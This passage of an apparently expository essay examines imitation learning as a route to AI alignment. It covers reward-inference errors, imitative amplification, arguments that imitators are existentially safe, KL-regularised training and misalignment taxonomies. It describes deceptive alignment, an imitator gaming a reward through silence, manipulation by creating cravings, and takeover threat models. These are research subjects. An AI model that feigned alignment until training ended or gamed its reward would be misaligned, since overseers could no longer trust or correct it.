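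Designers may also want the reward to rank the remaining policies correctly, for instance so that the system makes a sensible second choice when the fruit runs out. The noisy choice model guarantees a correct ranking only if nothing except its value for β is wrong. Likewise, causal entropy maximisation, another standard model, guarantees one only if nothing except the weight it gives to randomness is wrong.

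None of these models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate first expected a slight error to give a nearly right reward, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one. This distance is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when their rankings are exactly opposite.

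The cancelling rewards show how this can happen. Suppose the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.98, and one situation has Φ = 1,000 while all the others have zero. Entering that situation adds 980 to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 1,000. At a rate of 0.98, the later subtraction counts as 980, so the two cancel and the learner can't tell whether they are part of the person's reward. If the person's rate is really 0.99, the subtraction counts as 990, and each visit incurs a penalty of 10 that is unrelated to what the person wants. If Φ were a million, the penalty would be 10,000. This matters in practice because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

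Tiny errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to serious errors in the inferred preferences. Someone who takes the doughnut 50.1% of the time and someone who takes it 49.9% of the time act almost identically, but under a model of noisy choice they have opposite preferences. This mistake may do little harm, because the distance ignores how strong the preferences are, and a person who chooses so evenly may hardly care. It does more harm if the person cares a lot but chooses almost at random.

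These theorems concern what a learner can guarantee, so they don't show that typical errors are this large. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might rule out the bad cases, but designers would have to be sure the restriction didn't also exclude the true reward.

### Aiming for acceptable instead of optimal

One approach is to assume that the demonstrator was *satisficing* rather than trying to do the best possible job. According to this theory, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s, people facing a hard decision settle for something good enough. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy whose results the demonstrator would accept.

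Their method needs a list of costs. For landing a simulated spacecraft, these include its distance from the pad and how fast it is spinning. If the learner's landing has lower costs than the demonstration on every item, the demonstrator should accept it, however they weigh one cost against another. The learner doesn't have to infer the weights. For each cost k, training penalises the learner by

max(0, αₖ(learner's cost − demonstrator's cost) + 1),

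where αₖ sets how sensitive the penalty is to that cost. The added 1 means that the learner has to beat the demonstration by a margin before the penalty disappears. A learner that already beats a clumsy demonstration by this margin gets no penalty from it, so the better demonstrations have more influence.

Shah and colleagues tested this with people who were not experts, using a game controller. Higher scores are better:

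| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 173 |
| Behaviour cloning | −75 |
| T-REX | −569 |
| T-REX with the listed costs | −310 |
| Satisficing, main version | 193 |
| Satisficing with costs learned from preferences | −487 |

The main version also beat the average demonstration on all five tasks where the demonstrators were partly trained programs. The last row shows how much depends on the list of costs. To prove that a policy is acceptable, Shah and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's standards depend only on the listed costs and that lower costs are always better. For the office worker, the designers would have to decide whether sugar counts as a cost. If they count it, they are adding a normative assumption that the worker's behaviour couldn't supply.

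### Training against many possible goals

A second response is to keep several goals in play. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call their method PAGAR. It works as follows:

1. Define the candidate rewards as those under which the demonstrators do nearly as well as anyone could.
2. Pick a candidate and train a second policy, the antagonist, to earn as much of it as possible.
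3. Search for the candidate under which the learner falls furthest behind the antagonist.
4. Train the learner to do better on that candidate, then repeat from step 2.

The learner ends up with a policy that does reasonably well under every candidate. Suppose the candidates for the office worker are a preference of 0.85 for the doughnut and a preference of 0.5 for the fruit. A system that serves doughnuts 63% of the time has the smallest worst-case loss:

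| System | Loss if the worker prefers the doughnut | Loss if the worker prefers the fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the worker (70% doughnuts) | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Pursues the inferred goal (100% doughnuts) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hedges between the goals (63% doughnuts) | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Hedging protects the worker only if the true goal is among the candidates, which depends on what "nearly as well" means in step 1. The worker's choices lose 0.25 if the worker prefers the doughnut and 0.35 if the worker prefers the fruit. If the designers allow a loss of up to 0.4, both goals qualify. If they allow only 0.3, only the doughnut goal qualifies, and the system serves doughnuts every day. In setting this limit, the designers are in effect assuming how badly the person chooses. Zhou and Li recommend starting with a strict limit and adjusting it based on the results.

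In Zhou and Li's experiments, PAGAR learned to get through two kinds of maze with less practice than the standard methods it builds on, even from a single demonstration. It also outperformed them when the learner was moved to mazes with different layouts. On simulated robots that had to learn from recordings alone, PAGAR raised the average score on three of four tasks, for example from 80.8 to 92.9 on a two-legged runner, and left the fourth unchanged. But the demonstrations came from experts, so these tests don't show how well PAGAR handles systematic mistakes in demonstrations.

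### Pursuing the wrong goal or copying the mistake

In the doughnut example, pursuing the inferred goal removes the worker's remaining errors if that goal is right. If it is wrong, the loss is only 0.15 a day higher than from copying the worker. On these figures, pursuing the inferred goal has a lower expected loss than copying the worker as long as the goal has more than about a 37% chance of being right.

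The danger grows when the system can do things the person couldn't. Suppose it can order a tray of ten doughnuts. The inferred reward values the tray at 8.5 more than ten pieces of fruit, so the system orders one every day. If each doughnut is really worth 0.5 less than a piece of fruit, the daily loss is 5. A system that copies the worker has no recordings of anyone ordering a tray, so it will probably go on serving one snack at a time. Its loss stays close to the worker's, at least in familiar situations.

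Shah and colleagues found that pursuing an inferred reward can give uneven results. With the partly trained programs as teachers, T-REX scored higher than behaviour cloning on two tasks and lower on three, and with human teachers it crashed far more badly. They explain that training hard on an estimated reward often improves a few costs while the others get much worse. When balancing a pole on a cart, T-REX kept the pole almost perfectly upright but moved the cart much more than the demonstrators did. They did little tuning of any method, so a better implementation might narrow the gap.

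A system that pursues an inferred goal may even score higher by changing what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give manipulative advertising as a mild example. Suppose a system can score 10 by serving a person's ordinary wants. If it instead creates a craving and feeds it, it scores 1,000 if the craving is what the person truly wants and 5 if the ordinary wants are. If the system gives the craving a 1% probability of being what the person truly wants, creating it has an expected score of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5, or about 15, so the system will create it. A system that just copies people would do this only if its demonstrators had.

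## The proposal to make advanced AI safe by imitating people

Some researchers hope that imitating people could keep even a very capable AI system safe. Such a system inherits people's faults, but it should also inherit their reluctance to do anything drastic.

Evan Hubinger, lead author of the paper that distinguished inner from outer alignment, calls a loss function *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that performs optimally on it is at least trying to do what we want. A loss is a score that training makes as small as it can, such as the average of −log π(a | s) in behaviour cloning. If L(M) is the loss of a model M and L* is the lowest loss any model can reach, the definition requires every M with L(M) = L* to be at least trying to do what we want.

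No real training run reaches the optimum, but it still matters because a score can match what people want at one level of ability and stop matching it at a higher one. For example, a robot rewarded for each cup it puts away may learn to put the same cup away repeatedly. If the optimum is acceptable, further training at least moves the model towards acceptable behaviour, although it can still go wrong on the way.

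### Imitating a person who can consult the model

A system that imitates one person can't do much that the person couldn't. *Imitative amplification* is meant to get round this limit. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes it as a loop:

1. A person answers a question, and may put smaller questions to the current model M along the way. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the person and the model working together.
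2. Training adjusts M so that its own answers match those of Amp(M).
3. The person answers new questions with the improved M, and the loop repeats.

Suppose a person wants to know whether a dam is safe. They ask the model M about the rock, the concrete and the largest likely flood, and combine the answers. Once M can imitate that whole process, a person can consult it on a bigger question, such as where to build ten dams.

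The loop settles when M = Amp(M), meaning M answers exactly as a person consulting M would. That person is in effect consulting other people, who consult others in turn. Paul Christiano named this endless tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If everyone asks three questions, the person at the top and three layers of helpers make 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 people. Reaching HCH exactly would take unlimited data, training time and model size.

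Hubinger argues for the method on the grounds that we know its optimum, a tree containing only people, whom the designers can choose and instruct. If the designers instead train M to give answers that a person consulting M would approve of, the optimum is a tree in which people alternate with models that seek approval. People can approve of a bad answer because it is persuasive. Asking the person to write an answer first and then rate how close M came might not help, because reading M's answer could change the rating. Hubinger has a similar worry about debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge. Nobody knows what perfect play looks like, and false claims are sometimes easier to argue for than true ones.

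However, the tree may not be very capable. Hubinger notes that if some problems need a flash of insight that nobody can break into smaller questions, imitative amplification won't solve them.

### Honest mistakes and the word "trying"

Under the definition, a model only has to *try* to do what we want because, Hubinger explains, even a perfect imitator of HCH would copy its mistakes. If the people in the tree misjudge the strength of concrete, the model misjudges it too. Hubinger still wants to call such a model aligned, and acknowledges that the argument only works with a definition that allows for honest failures.

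By the same accounting as for the cup robot, the objective gap is zero and the demonstrator gap is unchanged. The tree may even widen the demonstrator gap. If each of the 40 people has a 1% chance of making an error that nobody else catches, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. People could lower this chance by checking each other's work, but not if they all believe the same falsehood.

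Honest mistakes can also be very large. A comment on *clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a later post by Hubinger, gives the example of a researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. Excusing this researcher is reasonable when judging whether they meant harm, but less helpful when deciding whether to put a copy of them in charge of an AI project.

### Same answers, different computations

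Another objection is that a loss usually measures only a model's answers. For any optimal model, we can imagine another that first hacks the computer it runs on and then gives the same answers. Its loss is just as low, so no loss function would pass Hubinger's test. Hubinger replies that the model's output should include every channel through which it affects the world. This excludes the hacking model, but it assumes a loss that nobody uses in practice, since developers compare text with text.

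A reader raised a related objection to Hubinger's later definition, which requires the best possible loss on every input the model receives, in use as well as in training. A long enough list of memorised answers would meet this requirement, but such a list isn't trying to do anything, so no objective can satisfy the definition if memorisation never counts as trying.

### Trees of people can go wrong

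Hubinger doubts that HCH would be dangerous, because it is "just a bunch of humans" with careful instructions. But human society is also made up of humans, and it often does things that no single member would choose. A bad idea could also spread through the tree, because a person corrupted by a misleading argument or threat can give answers that corrupt whoever asked the question. Designers could protect people by showing each of them only a tiny piece of the problem, but those people might then carry out the steps of a program that none of them understands and that could be doing anything.

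Hubinger responds that people can be instructed not to run arbitrary programs, and that if this makes the tree too weak, it is a failure of competitiveness, not alignment. But by that reasoning any tree can be made safe, for instance by telling everyone to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger conceded this and argued instead that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than misaligned. That is plausible, but it is a guess about how people would behave in an organisation that has never existed.

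### Can perfect prediction be dangerous?

Because imitation is a form of prediction, any danger in prediction is also a danger in imitation. One suggested danger involves an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data. Some of those programs might simulate intelligent beings who predict accurately for a while and then insert a false prediction to influence our world. Hubinger counted this as a failure of outer alignment.

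The reply is that false predictions increase the model's loss. If optimal performance means the lowest loss on every input the model ever receives, an optimal imitator always answers as the person would and can't make false predictions to manipulate anyone. The danger comes from models that match the person throughout training but behave differently later. These models aren't optimal, but the training results don't show this, so the danger is a learning gap between the trained model and an optimal imitator.

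Predictions that affect their own truth are an exception. A widely trusted forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail. A system scored on the accuracy of its forecasts over its lifetime may do best by giving forecasts that make the world easier to predict. An imitator that only has to match what a person has already written doesn't have this problem.

### No person has ever taken over the world

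Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the narrower claim that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and training pushes an imitator to be hard to distinguish from one.

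They then rebut six counterarguments. One, which they credit to David Krueger, is that a learner that prefers short descriptions could pick "achieve this goal in the best possible way" over "achieve it as a person would", because the first may be a shorter description of some human actions. The danger is that the best possible way to achieve almost anything might include seizing control of everyone's resources.

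Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all of its data, and that a model that acts like a person in most situations but like a perfect planner in a few special ones is more complicated than a model that always acts like a person. They add that even very thorough human effort, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to make certain of success. This seems right for a learner with plenty of varied data, but it is less reassuring for one with little data, given that training on insecure code has made chatbots hostile on subjects unrelated to the code.

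Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper is the source of another counterargument, known as *deceptive alignment*. Suppose a goal-directed part forms inside the imitator. It works out that training will alter it if the imitator's answers are poor, so it makes the imitator answer well until training ends, and then pursues its own goal. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons for doubt:

- **Beliefs.** This part would have to believe that its choices affect a world that lasts beyond the next training step. It has never observed such an effect, and it doesn't need the belief to help predict what people do.
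- **Survival.** The imitator must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the scheming part has only one useful job, which is to approve that answer every time. They remark that "a rock could do that", so training should gradually convert the scheming part to something more useful.

They say that the point about survival isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. They also note that the original examples of deceptive alignment involve systems that learn from reward, so the argument needs adapting before it applies to imitators.

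### What the argument covers

When Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader accepted its conclusion but not its reasoning. The reader argued that no human has taken over the world because none has been able to, which is little evidence of what people would do if they could. The reader thought imitators are safe mainly because they won't have godlike powers. Another reader replied that most people stop wanting more wealth and power at some point, and that many imitators would exist at once and limit each other. The two also disagreed about how many people would take $10 trillion without others' broad consent. The first reader would be surprised if it were under 10%.

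The critic is right about the first half of the argument, since history can't show what people would do with powers that nobody has had. The objection doesn't apply to the second half, that very few people would accept extinction, because that claim is about motives. But even very few may be too many for a system with many copies. Suppose one person in a million would let everyone die if they had the power. If an exact imitator of the whole population acted as a randomly chosen person in each of ten million conversations, it would act as such a person about ten times. We would then be protected because each copy has little power and the other copies would oppose it.

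A comment on *Just Imitate Humans?* raises the concern that people aren't safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so imitations of them aren't either. Running thousands of copies at high speed might be one of those circumstances.

The argument also doesn't rule out the smaller harms. People commit fraud, bully each other and drive through stop signs, and a good imitator of people will sometimes do the same. Cohen and Hutter don't claim otherwise. They want regulators to restrict systems that plan over the long term to maximise a reward, and to treat imitators more lightly. But the argument doesn't cover the leading language models, which aren't pure imitators because developers also train them with rewards.

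Cole Wyeth goes further in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, arguing that an aligned AI has to both understand a person's values and care about them, and that the caring is hard to build in. A faithful imitator doesn't need the caring added separately, because a good model of someone, when run, pursues that person's values as they would. Wyeth accepts that faithful imitation is difficult, because the imitator has to keep acting like the person in new situations and over long periods. It would also have to learn new things during a long project as the person would, and current training methods don't provide this.

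### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents a theorem that addresses part of this difficulty. The paper considers a world that never restarts, whereas earlier theory assumed that the learner could start over. For example, a sales representative who offends a client can't try again with a fresh copy of the client.

Their imitator begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. At every step it does the following:

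1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it, where α is a small number set by the designers.
3. For each action a, find the lowest probability that any kept model gives it: p(a) = min π′(a | history), over the kept models π′.
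4. Take action a with probability p(a). With the remaining probability, θ = 1 − Σ p(a), ask the demonstrator to act instead.

Suppose two models of the kitchen staff remain:

| | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cup upside down | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Put it the right way up | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Ask the staff | | | 20% |

When the models agree, the imitator never asks for help. When they disagree, the only actions it takes without help are those to which every model gives a high probability. If the kept models include the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator can't choose any action more often than the demonstrator would, so it will never choose an action that the demonstrator never takes.

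Let w be the prior weight of the true model and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays on the kept list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove a limit on requests for help:

expected sum of θ³ over all time ≤ s, where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

An infinite sum can stay finite only if its terms shrink toward zero, so the imitator queries the demonstrator less and less often. Finally, they prove that any event that is extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the true model stays on the list.

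The limits are very loose. With w = 0.1, α = 0.01 and two possible actions, s is about 504 million. Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee about unlikely events is then informative only when the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻³⁴⁵⁰⁰, so it gives no protection against a one-in-a-billion accident. In practice, it is useful only for things the demonstrator would never do.

In a small simulation, the imitator did much better than the limits suggest. It learned to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Each client wanted four features, such as a Michelin star, to appear with particular frequencies, and would quit if there was strong evidence that the frequencies were wrong. Over 20 runs, the imitator averaged 487 requests for help per run, about 4% of the roughly 12,000 recommendations,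 and no client ever quit.

The theorem assumes the true demonstrator is on the list of models, and Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. The designers also have to set α well below w without knowing w.

Christiano raised a further problem in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post about the theorem. Suppose there are 1,000 models and 1,000 decisions, and on every decision one model disagrees with the other 999. Usually the odd one out is wrong, but on one decision it is the true model, and the other 999 recommend a catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell which decision this is, so it has to request help every time. The number of requests then grows in proportion to 1/w, and for a realistic model of a person, w could be smaller than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

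Cohen replied that most wrong models of a person would make ordinary mistakes early on, and the imitator would quickly discard them. After that, the number of requests depends on the ratio of the treacherous models' weight to the true model's weight. Another participant sketched an algorithm whose requests grow roughly in proportion to this ratio. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the method useless. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure it.

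Asking for help also introduces the demonstrator's mistakes, as it does in DAgger. And if many copies of the system run important services, they might all stop to ask for help at the same time.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers who train an imitator further with rewards usually limit how much its behavior may change, so that it doesn't game the reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this limit can fail to keep the system's behavior close to that of the people it imitated.

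The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a new policy π and an imitator β, KL(π‖β) is the average of log(π(a)/β(a)) over the actions that π takes, measured in *nats* if the logarithm is natural. Suppose a person never presses a certain button. The imitator otherwise matches the person, but it has too little data to rule out pressing the button and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is very close to the person, at KL(person‖β) = −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator is at distance zero from it, but its distance from the person, KL(π‖person), is infinite because it sometimes does something the person never does.

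Training with rewards can enlarge that 1%. A policy that *always* presses the button is only log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator always leaves openings of this kind. The mechanism works as follows:

1. The imitator considers every program that might describe the person, and gives shorter programs more weight.
2. For each program, there is a variant that behaves identically until some new event E happens, and pursues the reward from then on.
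3. If E has never happened, no data can count against the variant. It loses weight only for its extra length. An extra Δ bits of code cost it a factor of 2^Δ.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives the variant a small share of its belief. The policy can switch to the variant's behaviour by paying for that share once, and then follow it at no further cost.

If Δ is 20 bits, the share is about one in a million and the switch adds at most 14 nats, however long the policy runs afterwards. Δ is small when both the event and the reward are simple to describe.

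More data hardly helps, because the result doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen. A simple event stops being new once it appears in the data, but other new ones keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The researchers tested for the effect in Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. One copy played a student, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher. The teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, with higher rewards for replies that sounded more positive. Its total divergence from the original Mixtral was limited to either 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens.

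The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student usually responded to silence with an empty reply. Each empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and many fit into one conversation. With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them. As the theory predicts, it used most of its allowance in the first few replies and then stayed silent, which used little more. Empty replies were no less common in longer conversations.

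An allowance of 10 nats lets a model always do something that the imitator does in only one of every e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations, it rated the original model's better than the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time.

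The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a policy can adopt simple behaviour to which an imitator still assigns some probability. It doesn't show that seeking the reward is simple, which the theory's more alarming conclusion requires. The behaviour in the experiment was silence, which is far from catastrophic.

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring a policy's distance from the imitator that asks for help. If the true demonstrator is on the imitator's list of possible demonstrators, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The system would have to stop and ask for help when no action is safe enough. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Comparing several separately trained models might be a start, but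 Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

A reader on LessWrong questioned whether Cohen and colleagues had found a weakness specific to imitation, arguing that a system that can work out what would earn a reward in a new situation can probably work out what normal behaviour would be there too. Another reader answered that rewards carry over further than normal behaviour does, since people would reward a system for curing malaria even if it took steps no person would think of. A strict limit would block some of those steps along with the dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback, and expect their remedy to allow performance that is decently above human level but short of the best possible.

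## Where classification schemes place these failures

When a robot leaves water in one cup in ten, its makers could replace the demonstrators, add a sensor, change the training objective, or record demonstrations in more kitchens. Most of these changes would not fix any given fault, so a classification scheme is useful if it identifies the one that would.

### Wishes, blueprints and behaviour

In 2018, researchers at DeepMind distinguished three descriptions of a system's task. The *ideal specification* is what the designers want, the *design specification* is what they build in, and the *revealed specification* is what the system does. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates them with a robot that moves a mug. Its designers want it to move the mug quickly without breaking anything. They build in a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalises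 slowness. The robot's behaviour in a real room may match neither the designers' wishes nor the formula.

In imitation learning, it is less obvious what belongs to the design. The demonstrations have to count as part of it, along with the training objective, because the objective alone doesn't favour any particular behaviour and the demonstrations determine which behaviour the model learns. As Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, the same imitation objective can teach a model to write a helpful tutorial or a deceptive phishing email.

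Rudner and Toner give an example of a specification problem caused by copying people's decisions. Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars, and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired. This design selected for similarity to past hires, but Amazon wanted strong candidates. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Yet the same brief describes learning from demonstrations as a method that "circumvents specification problems", limited mainly by what people can demonstrate.

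If the recorded demonstrations count as part of the design, several failures fall into the gap between the ideal and the design. They include learning from beginners who fumble with a robot arm, drivers who roll through stop signs and writers who believe myths. A goal that a system infers from someone's behaviour also falls into this gap, because the designers build in an assumption about how people choose. The rolling stop that Tesla's engineers programmed by hand does not, because the car did what they wanted. Rudner and Toner note that a well-specified system can still cause harm if its designers are indifferent to that harm.

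The scheme is harder to apply to situations that nobody recorded. Suppose the kitchen robot handles a teapot for the first time and turns it upside down, and the lid falls out and breaks. If the design is "whatever the staff would do", we have to ask the staff. If they would have kept the teapot upright, the robot departed from its design. If they would have turned it over too, the design was wrong. But nobody asked them before training, so their answer can't have affected the robot. In both cases, the repair is also the same: record someone handling teapots properly.

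### Wrong signal or wrong lesson

A more common distinction is between misspecification and misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines goal misspecification as giving a system a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. In one experiment, training on feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws an incorrect general lesson from its training data. The report's example is a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

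The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used a stricter definition, which required the system to follow an objective correctly in training and then apply it in unintended ways in a *different environment*. The chatbot that states birthdays it doesn't know fits the 2026 definition but not the 2025 one. It learned a wrong general lesson, to answer firmly, but it fails on the same kind of question it saw in training.

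Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a narrower definition that excludes plain incompetence. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new situation,

- the model has the abilities it needs for the intended goal, or could acquire them with a little tuning,
- its behaviour doesn't serve that goal, and
- its behaviour does serve some other goal well.

The model doesn't need an internal representation of the other goal. By this definition, the cloned racing kart that fell off its track had an ordinary generalisation failure, because falling off the track doesn't competently achieve any other goal.

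Two of their examples involve imitation directly. In the first, they gave Gopher, a large DeepMind language model, ten example dialogues in its prompt. In each, a user asked for the value of an expression like *j + o − 6*, and the computer asked for the two unknown values before answering. Gopher handled one or three unknowns well, but when asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?". Every demonstration was correct, and the prompt also told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables. But no example showed an expression without unknowns, so "ask at least one question first" fitted the examples as well as the intended rule did.

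In the other example, an agent moved around a simulated 3D world full of obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could see its past rewards. During training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the right order, sometimes disappearing partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert, remember the order and carry on alone.

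Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still navigated well, but it followed the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to the next, collecting penalties that it could see, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they class as a failure of ability.

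This agent was rewarded only for the spheres it visited itself, not for imitating, although it was also trained to predict where its partner was. It learned to imitate because copying the partner always earned it reward during training. It met the bad teacher only after training, so checking the training signal for errors would have found none. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns when to follow.

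More varied training did work in a simpler game with apples, shields and monsters. An agent trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. One trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. Shah and colleagues warn that their examples are weak evidence of how common misgeneralisation is, because they designed many of them to show it. The agent that followed the anti-expert is an exception because it already existed.

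This distinction helps designers choose a repair. If the signal was wrong, they should correct it, and if the system learned the wrong lesson, they should show it more kinds of situation. But outsiders often can't tell which happened. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suspected that the model had misgeneralised from harmless questions, where an informative answer was always good. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the signal was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent.

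### One kind of misalignment for each training stage

A scheme proposed in 2026 sorts the failures of language models by the stage of training that produced them:

| Training stage | What earns a good score | Typical misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction and supervised fine-tuning | Matching the recorded text | Human vices, such as pride and spite |
| Training on human preferences | A person's approval | Flattery |
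| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Passing the check | Ruthlessly satisfying the letter of the task |
| Reinforcement learning with a model as judge | Another model's approval | Overselling work and hiding its faults |

The first row's examples are Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife, and the model that became hostile after training on insecure code. One reader remarked that human vices in the training text don't explain why the Bing chatbot behaved so much worse than others of its time.

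Another reader objected that the imitation stages cause misalignment through misgeneralisation, while the other three reward the wrong thing. Misgeneralisation explains the hostile model, which extended a flaw in its code to conversations about boredom, but not a model that repeats the superstition about broken mirrors, because that model has learned exactly what the text contains.

Sometimes the data also contains none of the bad people that the first row suggests looking for. For example, the writers who looked up birthdays and stated them firmly had no vice for the model to copy. In other cases, the demonstrator has a vice listed further down the table. Models that learned from examples of cheating on tests acquired a ruthless habit through imitation alone. The same could happen when developers fine-tune one model on the output of another that learned from automatic checks. The kind of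 misalignment then depends on who or what produced the demonstrations, and only indirectly on the training stage.

The scheme still helps narrow the search for a failure's cause. If a chatbot flatters its users, its developers should probably check the preference ratings before they reread the pretraining text. For faults that come from imitation, one reader suggested that developers could, at least in principle, just change the training data. This is the right advice for myths and bugs, but it leaves out what to change the data to, which made a large difference when researchers compared deleting bad medical answers with correcting them.

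### Two outer kinds and five inner kinds

Another 2026 taxonomy keeps the division into outer and inner misalignment but splits both sides further. The outer kinds are:

- **Capabilities-based:** rewards for ability outweigh the training meant to produce good conduct.
- **Volition-based:** training doesn't reward quite what the developers meant, for instance because the graders make mistakes, know too little or don't represent the people they stand for.

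The inner kinds are:

- **Precocious:** a half-trained system acquires a goal of its own, realises this, and behaves well so that training leaves the goal alone.
- **Perfect-correlate:** the system pursues something that always accompanied the objective in training.
- **Gradient:** the rule that updates the system pushes it towards something other than the objective.
- **Overfit:** the system's abilities carry over to new conditions but its goals don't.
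- **Underfit:** the system doesn't follow the objective even in training.

If we replace "graders" with "demonstrators", volition-based failures include those caused by clumsy operators, drivers who roll through stop signs, writers who get facts wrong, and wrong assumptions about how an office worker chooses snacks. The category is too broad to help us choose a fix, because the driving failures need better drivers, the writing failures need fact-checking, and the snack failures need a better model of temptation.

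The categories of inner misalignment are more specific. The car that brakes only when its dashboard light is on is a good example of perfect-correlate misalignment. Classifying the failure this way helps identify a fix, which is to separate the two cues by covering the dashboard. An imitator that behaves well until training ends and then pursues its own goal is an example of precocious misalignment.

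The suggested fixes for overfitting are more training examples or a smaller model. The model trained on insecure code needed different examples, because all 6,000 of its examples contained the flaw and more like them wouldn't have helped.

The taxonomy also has a separate category for cases where the developers' intention is itself objectionable. Tesla's programmed rolling stop belongs there, and so does its request to exceed detected speed limits, if one thinks cars should obey them. Most other schemes use the designers' wishes as the standard, so they have no category for these cases.

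A reader and the taxonomy's author disagreed about how to separate outer from inner failures. The reader counted gradient misalignment as an outer failure. The author replied that any inner failure could then count as a failure to specify the right training, and instead called a failure outer if the objective differs from the intention and inner if the system differs from the objective.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

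Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, leave causes aside and ask whether a system makes the same error every time. They give a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. A model's *incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where it has no consistent mistake.

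Score a cup 1 if the robot handles it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the robot gets a given cup right with probability p, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). Averaged over all cups, four kitchen robots compare as follows, in percentage points:

| Robot | Cups wrong | From bias | From variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips at random on any cup | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Always wrong on cups with handles, a tenth of the total | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
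| Can't see cracks, discards a tenth of cups at random | 18 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Can't see cracks, puts every cup on the rack | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

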